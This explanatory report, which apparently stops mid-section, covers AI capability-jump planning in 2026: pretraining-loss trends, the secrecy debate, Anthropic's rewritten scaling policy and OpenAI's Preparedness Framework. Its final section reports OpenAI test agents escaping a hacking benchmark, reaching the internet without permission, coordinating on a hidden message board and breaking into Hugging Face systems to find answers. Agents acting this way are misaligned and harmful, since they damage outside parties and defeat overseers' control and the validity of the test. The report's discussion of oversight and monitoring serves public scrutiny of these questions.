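# Whether planning for sudden AI capability jumps can be done in the open

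## Capability jumps, contingency plans and the objection to secrecy

A capability jump is a rise in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do that is much faster than the preceding trend and leaves people little time to react. AI companies and governments prepare for one because legislation and inspection, the usual responses to a new technology, take years, and a jump might take months or less. Some of this preparation is public. Developers publish the capability levels at which they promise to add safeguards, and researchers publish accounts of crisis rehearsals. Other preparation stays inside companies and ministries, and some critics consider that secrecy itself dangerous.

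### A trend that bent in 2026

There is no agreed measure for detecting a capability jump, but one candidate is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, over an enormous body of writing. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the overall loss is the average across every token in a test text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and 0.9 gives 0.11, so lower is better.

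Companies rarely publish their models' pretraining loss. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), did so for OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Two days later METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, used the figures to estimate how fast loss was falling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) covers 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, whose loss OpenAI had measured on one fixed sample of its own code. It fits two joined straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token had been growing by about 2 percent a year, and was now growing by about 17 percent a year.

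The bend may have an ordinary explanation. A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so that two years of ordinary human research took effect at once. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described the company's Spud model, from about March 2026, in similar terms. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. If gw is right, the steep line should flatten once the backlog of research runs out, but it may not if AI systems are themselves producing the gains, and outsiders cannot yet tell which is the case.

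Even a real bend in loss is not the same as a jump in ability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Anyone tracking only loss would have missed most of the changes between those two models.

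The worry behind such measurements concerns AI systems that do AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues including Pachocki and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, describes a loop in which better AI enlarges the research workforce and the larger workforce builds better AI. It cites Anthropic's figure for the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 percent to 26 percent within about half a year in 2026. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, because new ideas then get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. The paper cites estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that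 range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Many things could prevent a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues say that if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software advances alone could not set one off. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers another doubt, that some improvements in method help only at very large scale. Gains made while computing power was growing may therefore exaggerate what better software can do alone. Davidson thinks the resulting drag is small, but his conclusion rests on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.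 The disagreement is partly about theory but largely about data held by a few firms.

### Four kinds of preparation

Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare for an intelligence explosion because events during one would move too fast for normal policymaking. They recommend emergency plans and war games. People use several terms for such preparation, often interchangeably.

A contingency plan is a decision made in advance about who will do what if a specific event happens. For example, a school's head might decide in October that if snow closes the roads by six in the morning, the deputy will text the parents and lessons will move online.

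An if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky has described at length for AI, is a promise that if a model reaches capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that work will be delayed if they are not. Parents make one when they tell the neighbours that they will fence the pool by the time their toddler can open the garden gate, and will keep it empty until they do. The toddler's being able to open the gate corresponds to what AI developers call a capability threshold, the stated level of ability that triggers the commitment.

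An emergency protocol is a written procedure for detecting, escalating and containing an incident once it has begun. An example is the card beside a restaurant fryer that lists who shuts off the gas, what to smother the flames with and when to call the fire brigade. A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which officials or staff talk through their response to a fictional scenario as it unfolds. A family holds one over dinner by asking what each of them would do if the smoke alarm went off at night, and may find out that the only key to the back door is in somebody's coat.

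Pachocki's post proposes an if-then plan in which developers would adopt "common limits" on loss and other measurements, and would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss curve but warned that loss does not account for reinforcement learning.

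Outsiders cannot see a model in internal deployment, meaning one that its developer uses inside the company before or without releasing it publicly.

### The objection to secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, set out the objection to secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025). By AGI, artificial general intelligence, he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive job. He guessed that companies typically announced a capability three to nine months after it first appeared internally, and he expected their leaders to lengthen that gap as the stakes rose. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report on internal deployment that the safety organisation Apollo Research published the same week, notes that public attention goes to how AI systems interact with the public, even though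 the most advanced systems are first used inside the companies that build them. Both works are mainly about secret systems, but some steps of the objection apply better than others to secret plans.

Kokotajlo's objection to secrecy starts from the premise that outsiders cannot check the work. He expects that a few dozen people would judge whether the newest system is trustworthy, and that a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. He recalls the Manhattan Project physicists who feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, did the calculations and concluded that it was safe. He expects the equivalent arguments about AI to involve fewer calculations and more speculation. He proposes that companies give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use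 internally, and that they publish a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the system does not endanger the public. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem.

That argument is persuasive for systems, where a flaw may show up only after thousands of people have tested them, but less so for plans. A few experienced outside readers can probably find the flaws in an emergency protocol if they are allowed to read it. Even regulators see little at present. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either cover internal AI research poorly or do not specify which indicators a company must report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 conference paper, sorts the missing information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

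Kokotajlo also objects that secrecy concentrates power. If the secret project succeeds and the system does what its makers want, he argues, a tiny group would hold unprecedented power over everyone else and could use the system to take over the government. He also describes smaller temptations, such as leaders who fear prosecution for reckless decisions and might ask their AI how to avoid it. He thinks telling the president would not help much, because a president whom the company had already won over would treat a whistleblower as a traitor. Kokotajlo concedes that under his own proposals the same small group would still make the decisions, though more people would take part in the discussion. Openness is therefore at best a partial check on power. The part of a contingency plan that matters here is the line naming who decides, and a company could publish that line with almost no downside.

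The claim that rivals assume the worst is the weakest of the premises, and Kokotajlo does not quite make it. He used to think that announcing milestones would spur competitors to race harder. He now thinks that they will race about as hard as they can regardless, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway, just as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while it was still secret from Congress. Chan and colleagues express the fear of misjudgement more clearly, warning that if one state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one, others could threaten or take pre-emptive action. The two arguments are hard to combine, because a rival with good spies does not need to guess, while a rival without them may well guess badly but would also learn something useful from disclosure. The Soviet example is also weak evidence about competing American firms, which lack a state intelligence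 service's means of spying on each other's laboratories. A narrower claim still holds, which is that publishing the existence of a plan and its stopping conditions can reassure a rival without telling it how to build anything.

Finally, secrecy leaves errors uncorrected. Kokotajlo distinguishes two kinds of failure in alignment (the match between what a system pursues and what its makers intended). Some leave the system open to repair, while others lead it to prevent people from noticing the fault. Once systems are more capable than their overseers and have wide permissions, a single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic. He thinks secret development would most likely produce a misaligned system that its few overseers believe to be aligned, partly because they have strong motives to believe it. Secret plans can also contain unnoticed errors, such as an outdated phone number or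 a threshold that measures the wrong thing, because nobody with a reason to complain reads them.

The loss data offer a small test of this premise. Within two weeks of OpenAI's release, METR had calculated the acceleration, gw had proposed a rival explanation, Ord had questioned the measurement and Anthropic had published a comparable curve. None of this could have happened if OpenAI had kept the figures private. The responses produced specific criticisms that OpenAI or others can now check, though they did not produce agreement.

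### What openness costs

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, carefully defends Kokotajlo's earlier view that openness would feed a race won by whoever cut corners on safety. It distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Sharing safety techniques and goals looks beneficial in both the short and the long run. Sharing code and science, and possibly capabilities, could tighten the competition around the time when advanced AI arrives. This would be harmful because it would shrink the leader's lead. A developer a year ahead of its nearest rival can spend six months on safety and still finish first, while a developer one month ahead cannot. In a tight enough race, no developer can win while using a safety method that takes time or reduces performance.

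Pachocki acknowledges in his post that publishing the loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he judges that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. Kokotajlo likewise accepts that his proposals would let bad actors find out about various things sooner, though he thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate the harm. Under his compromise, the public would know what the latest systems can do and could criticise the decision-makers, and scientists could study the models, but the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let anyone who had them run it) would not be released.

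Contingency plans fall into two of Bostrom's categories. The safeguards that a developer will apply are a safety technique, which he thinks the developer should share. The measurement that triggers them is information about capability, which he is unsure whether the developer should share.

### The layers of a plan

The owners of a plan can therefore publish some parts and withhold others. The table uses Pachocki's loss limit as an example, as if it were a finished plan.

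| Layer | What it settles | In a plan built on a loss limit |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Whether anyone has a plan | Developers announce that they have agreed on a limit |
| Triggers | What sets the plan in motion | The loss figure that no new model may go below |
| Responses | What happens then | Pretraining stops until monitoring reaches a milestone |
| Who decides | Who declares the trigger met, and who may lift the response | An executive, a board or an outside adjudicator |
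| Operational details | How staff carry it out | Which machines stop, who holds the passwords, whom to call |
| Live evidence | Whether the trigger has been met | The newest model's loss, with the data and code behind it |

In practice, the trigger and the evidence can be published separately. In November 2026 OpenAI published evidence before anyone had agreed on a trigger. A company could also publish a strict limit but keep its measurements private, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was complying. Three of Kokotajlo's colleagues, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), support a loss limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but note that Pachocki's post does not specify an adjudicator. They also show why one is needed. A model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinitely bad loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable, so a developer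 could comply with the limit while building something dangerous. That trick would be obvious, but to catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training algorithms and datasets, which are among the things a company least wants its competitors to see. The trigger can therefore be public from the first day, but the evidence probably can't be published in full, and somebody outside the company still has to examine it.

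Calling a plan "open" or "secret" hides all of this. Four questions get further with any particular case.

- What did its owners publish? A press release that mentions a plan covers only the first layer.
- What did they withhold? Sometimes they say so, by blacking out passages or listing what they removed. Sometimes the gap becomes visible only after an incident.
- Who outside saw the withheld part? A regulator, an auditor and a friendly consultant all count as outsiders, but they differ in whether they can speak publicly and whether the company can overrule them.
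- Did the plan do its work? For an if-then commitment, this means that work actually waited when the safeguards were missing. For an emergency protocol, it means that people noticed the incident and contained it, and for an exercise, that somebody changed something afterwards. A plan whose trigger nobody has met has no record yet, and from outside it can look exactly like a plan that failed without anyone noticing.

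## Anthropic's published capability thresholds and their 2026 rewrite

In September 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that if-then commitments would let companies act while experts still disagreed about whether dangerous AI was a few years away, decades away or might never arrive. A company that waited for agreement could act too late, and one that imposed heavy safeguards at once could hold back a useful technology needlessly. Under an if-then commitment, a company decides in advance how it will respond if a model gains a particular dangerous capability, whenever that happens. Karnofsky's main example was a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could promise to make sure, before offering such a model, that customers could not easily get that help from it, and to delay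 the model if necessary. Someone who thinks such a model is thirty years away gives up almost nothing by agreeing to this.

The idea suits a capability jump because nobody has to predict one. But somebody must be able to tell when the capability has arrived, and the developer must still want to keep its commitment then. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such a commitment a year before Karnofsky's essay, and in 2026 it had trouble meeting both conditions. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later went to work at the company.

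### How the policy worked until 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, the central promise was that each level of capability would come with safeguards meant to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level.

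To keep that promise, Anthropic had to notice in time that a model was nearing a threshold. It committed to testing its models every three months and to leaving a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods that use it. The margin was meant to protect against a jump in capability between tests. Anthropic dropped the figure in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024. In its online history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence, and that it saw minimal risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. It added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. In effect, Anthropic removed its protection against a jump on the assumption that none was near.

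The old policy worked best in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It did this without having shown that the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards, ready on the day of release, included input and output filters and tighter security for the model's weights. Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the threat at this level came from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) than through theft by an employee. That argument is reasonable, but a standard is easier to meet if the developer can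 change it just before it applies.

The threshold for automating AI research was much harder to evaluate. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the promise to pause. After four revisions, the current text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. It has four capability thresholds, and for each it lists the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and those that it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

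| Threshold | What Anthropic plans | What it recommends for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous |
| AI replaces the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and brief policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument, covering well-funded teams |
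| AI that people rely on heavily could sabotage its developer's work | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that sabotage will not raise the odds of a later catastrophe |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research | Log and check all critical AI development, study new security methods, test alignment and safeguards harder | A strong argument that neither states, nor company insiders, nor the models themselves will cause catastrophe |

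Anthropic no longer lists the controls that a future threshold will require. It says it cannot yet specify these controls, or the tests that would show a threshold had been passed, and asks for a convincing argument instead. An argument is easier to adapt to surprises than a list, but outsiders will find it harder to say that a company has failed to produce one.

In the table's most demanding item, Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to stop any employee, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on how staff use the most capable models. This addresses Kokotajlo's fear that secret AI would hand power to a few executives, but Anthropic has not committed to following the recommendation alone.

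In place of the pause, Anthropic introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which contain "not hard commitments but rather public goals" that the company grades itself against. One goal was to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounties, which pay people to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it set the goal in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and marked it complete on 6 October after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. The deadline and original wording are public, so a reader can see that the company did not move the target, but Anthropic itself judged that the goal had been met.

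Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than earlier reports described, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds that such an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This partly addresses the gap around internal deployment, although Anthropic decides which models qualify.

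Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause now depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no one else will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its leading rivals can make such an argument and it cannot yet. If a rival adopts an effective safeguard that takes few resources, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to do the same.

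### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the risk to the world depends on every developer, so one company pausing while others carried on could make matters worse. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others.

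Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning its best-known pledge once keeping it might require a sacrifice. On the day of the rewrite, *Time* magazine reported in a headline that Anthropic had dropped its "flagship safety pledge". Chris Painter of METR told the magazine he worried that, without sharp thresholds, danger might build up gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, answered in a LessWrong post that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might loosen its commitments if other developers made none. He conceded that readers could easily have taken the RSP for a binding promise to stop even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also thought some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

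The reply is accurate about the earlier text, since a footnote in the 2024 version did reserve the right to lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. But in explaining the rewrite, Anthropic describes a world in which careful developers fall behind reckless ones and adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". This weakens the defence, because the company removed the pledge before the exception it had written into the pledge applied. The rewrite is also in tension with the strategy that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that rivals copy Anthropic's responsible practices because recruits and customers ask for them, and that people underestimate this effect. If so, a unilateral pledge was more valuable than the collective-action argument implies. Amodei could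 answer that a practice such as publishing risk analyses is easy to copy, whereas a pause is not.

### A doubling of the rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the closest to a capability jump. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. It defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress, meaning two years of baseline progress in one year.

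The policy's worked example starts from a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one. Because the gains compound, effective compute would then grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year, rather than 18-fold.

Anthropic stresses that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity. If AI tools doubled the pace of work on algorithms while the supply of chips grew as before, Anthropic's figures imply that efficiency would improve 9-fold in a year and computing power 3-fold, for a total of 27-fold. That is a year and a half of ordinary progress (9 to the power of 1.5 is 27), so the threshold would still be some way off.

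The rate of progress must exceed both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, and not extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must look likely to produce still greater acceleration if it continues. In Chan and colleagues' terms, this last condition roughly means that r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

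Anthropic has rewritten this definition twice since February. Version 3.0 was unclear about whether it meant faster progress or more productive researchers, and Anthropic chose faster progress in version 3.1. Version 3.4 excludes cases where AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down by as much, so the overall rate stays flat. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, and that the threshold exists to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. This reasoning is sound, but it means that AI could do most of the company's research without crossing the threshold. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

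### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of 15 July and concluded that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unredacted version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR, which read the private report, used one of its indicators to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. On the policy's example baseline, that would mean about 76-fold growth in a year against a threshold of 81-fold, a difference too small to measure reliably. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that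 they had already crossed the threshold.

The public learned of the next change from a prospectus, in which Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors before listing its shares. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of one paragraph. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

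One day before that last filing, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document that accompanies a model's release) gave Anthropic's view that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to "observe or expect" a doubling. This wording makes sense because benchmarks measure research that is already finished, so a company that waited for them would act late. But outsiders can dispute a measurement more easily than a forecast, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

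Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, relays a *Financial Times* report of the change that appeared the day before the listing. Painter's fear of a danger with no alarm looks well founded, because a reader had to compare drafts of a financial document to learn that the policy's most important threshold had been met.

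Little followed automatically. Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Its plans for this threshold include an "eyes on everything" system, in which AI checks logs of all critical development work for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is in the lead applies only when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Amodei describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so if he is right, the promise would seldom apply. Anthropic must obtain an external review only for individual models it concludes have crossed the threshold, and it has not said that any current model has.

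### What Anthropic withholds, and from whom

Risk Reports reach the public with passages missing. Anthropic gives four grounds for a redaction:

- legal obligations, such as export controls, national security restrictions and contracts
- intellectual property, including training methods and trade secrets
- public safety, where the information could help someone cause harm
- personal privacy

Anthropic's reasons "include but are not limited to" these. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a short justification. It warns that many of these justifications will be "very high-level".

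An external review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the report is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. The chief executive, the board, the official in charge of the policy or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. The trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its board, can also request a review at any time and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff.

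The reviewers see almost the full text, because Anthropic removes only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. It does not redact passages for them merely because they are sensitive. It asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were justified. They must keep confidential details secret but may otherwise publish what they like. At least 200 employees also receive the full text, and everyone with regular clearance receives a lightly redacted version. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full version. Anthropic restricted access because the company was growing and some material had become too sensitive, which leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version is misleading.

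METR's work shows how much the public can learn from this arrangement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined in October Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. They worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Unpublished examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

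That last finding is the best argument in this case for an external reviewer. Omitting the passages made the company look better than the full text did, and readers of the public report could not have known this. Because Anthropic allowed the review to be released unchanged, the public learned the direction of the error, but not the details.

The following month, METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason fits two of the company's four grounds, since the same detail may be both a trade secret and a hazard, and an outsider cannot tell which consideration prevailed. METR was free to state its main conclusions. It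 had also negotiated the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the headline result that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### The pacing steps of November 2026

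In September, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer and that risk prevention needed time to keep up. In the essay's second part, on 30 November, he announced Anthropic's response and proposed legislation on risk assessment, auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on self-improvement and the pace of development.

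Anthropic's main step was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. The time would go mainly into protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment. He denied that any incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also suspended the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could catch up. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable.

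Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate what these steps would achieve. The pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. A 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up throughout the acceleration, because it would slow each turn of the self-improvement loop. It would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively, on the generous assumption that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. All these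 estimates are medians of wide ranges.

The estimates measure how much later dangerous AI would arrive, which is only part of what Amodei wanted. A six-week delay gives security engineers six more weeks to work, even if the forecast date barely moves. Lifland's larger objection is that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown, which no company can achieve alone and which would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about safety without arguing for it.

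Anthropic announced how long the delay would last but not the level of security or alignment that would end it, so outsiders would not know if the work was still unfinished in January. A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose such a public deception. Evaluators with access to the company could answer Archimedes's question publicly if Anthropic let them.

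### What publication achieved

Publishing the thresholds did not bind Anthropic to keep them. Its board can change the RSP after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When it does, the company's only obligation to the public under the policy is to post the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences. The policy sets no penalty for weakening it. Some governments now require developers to publish such frameworks, but Anthropic wrote and rewrote this one as a voluntary document.

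Because its policy was public, Anthropic could not change it quietly in February 2026, as it could have changed an internal rule. The company keeps the old versions online, many with the edits marked, and the current policy's change log still contains the October 2024 entry in which Anthropic reaffirmed its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Critics could therefore compare the old promise with the new text within hours, and Karnofsky had to defend the change in public and concede that Anthropic had misled people about how firm the promise was.

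Readers cannot tell from the published versions whether the old text would have forced a pause that year. The 2025 policy had a threshold for dramatic acceleration and required safeguards once it was reached. Anthropic would have had to decide whether it had reached the threshold and whether its safeguards were sufficient. Its decision might have relied on the same forecasts that it redacted from METR's report in November.

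## OpenAI's Astra model and the threshold it crossed in August 2026

OpenAI also publishes capability thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but OpenAI still had a written one in August. Its evaluators then concluded they could not rule out that Astra had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability the company had defined. OpenAI announced this the next day, held back part of its work and released the model four weeks later. It had already slowed down because of an accident in July, so the published plan explains only part of the delay.

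### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a document first published in December 2023. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company tracks three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches High makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical could create an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model, so this threshold also covers models used only inside the company.

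A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish. OpenAI feared that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

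If a model became Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. It had not yet specified any. The framework's appendices describe safeguards only for High models, but OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical.

OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. A panel of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision and can do so without the panel. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may consult outside evaluators but does not have to. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch said at the time that the new version was clearly better than the old one, but objected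 that it did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked and so "isn't much of a commitment".

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 some OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. That model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI had left off the protections it uses in its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

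The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents (copies of a model that each work through a long task) rarely gave up on these 198. They found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, neither of which OpenAI had allowed, and began looking for the answers on other companies' systems. Of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board, 93 percent were among the 198.

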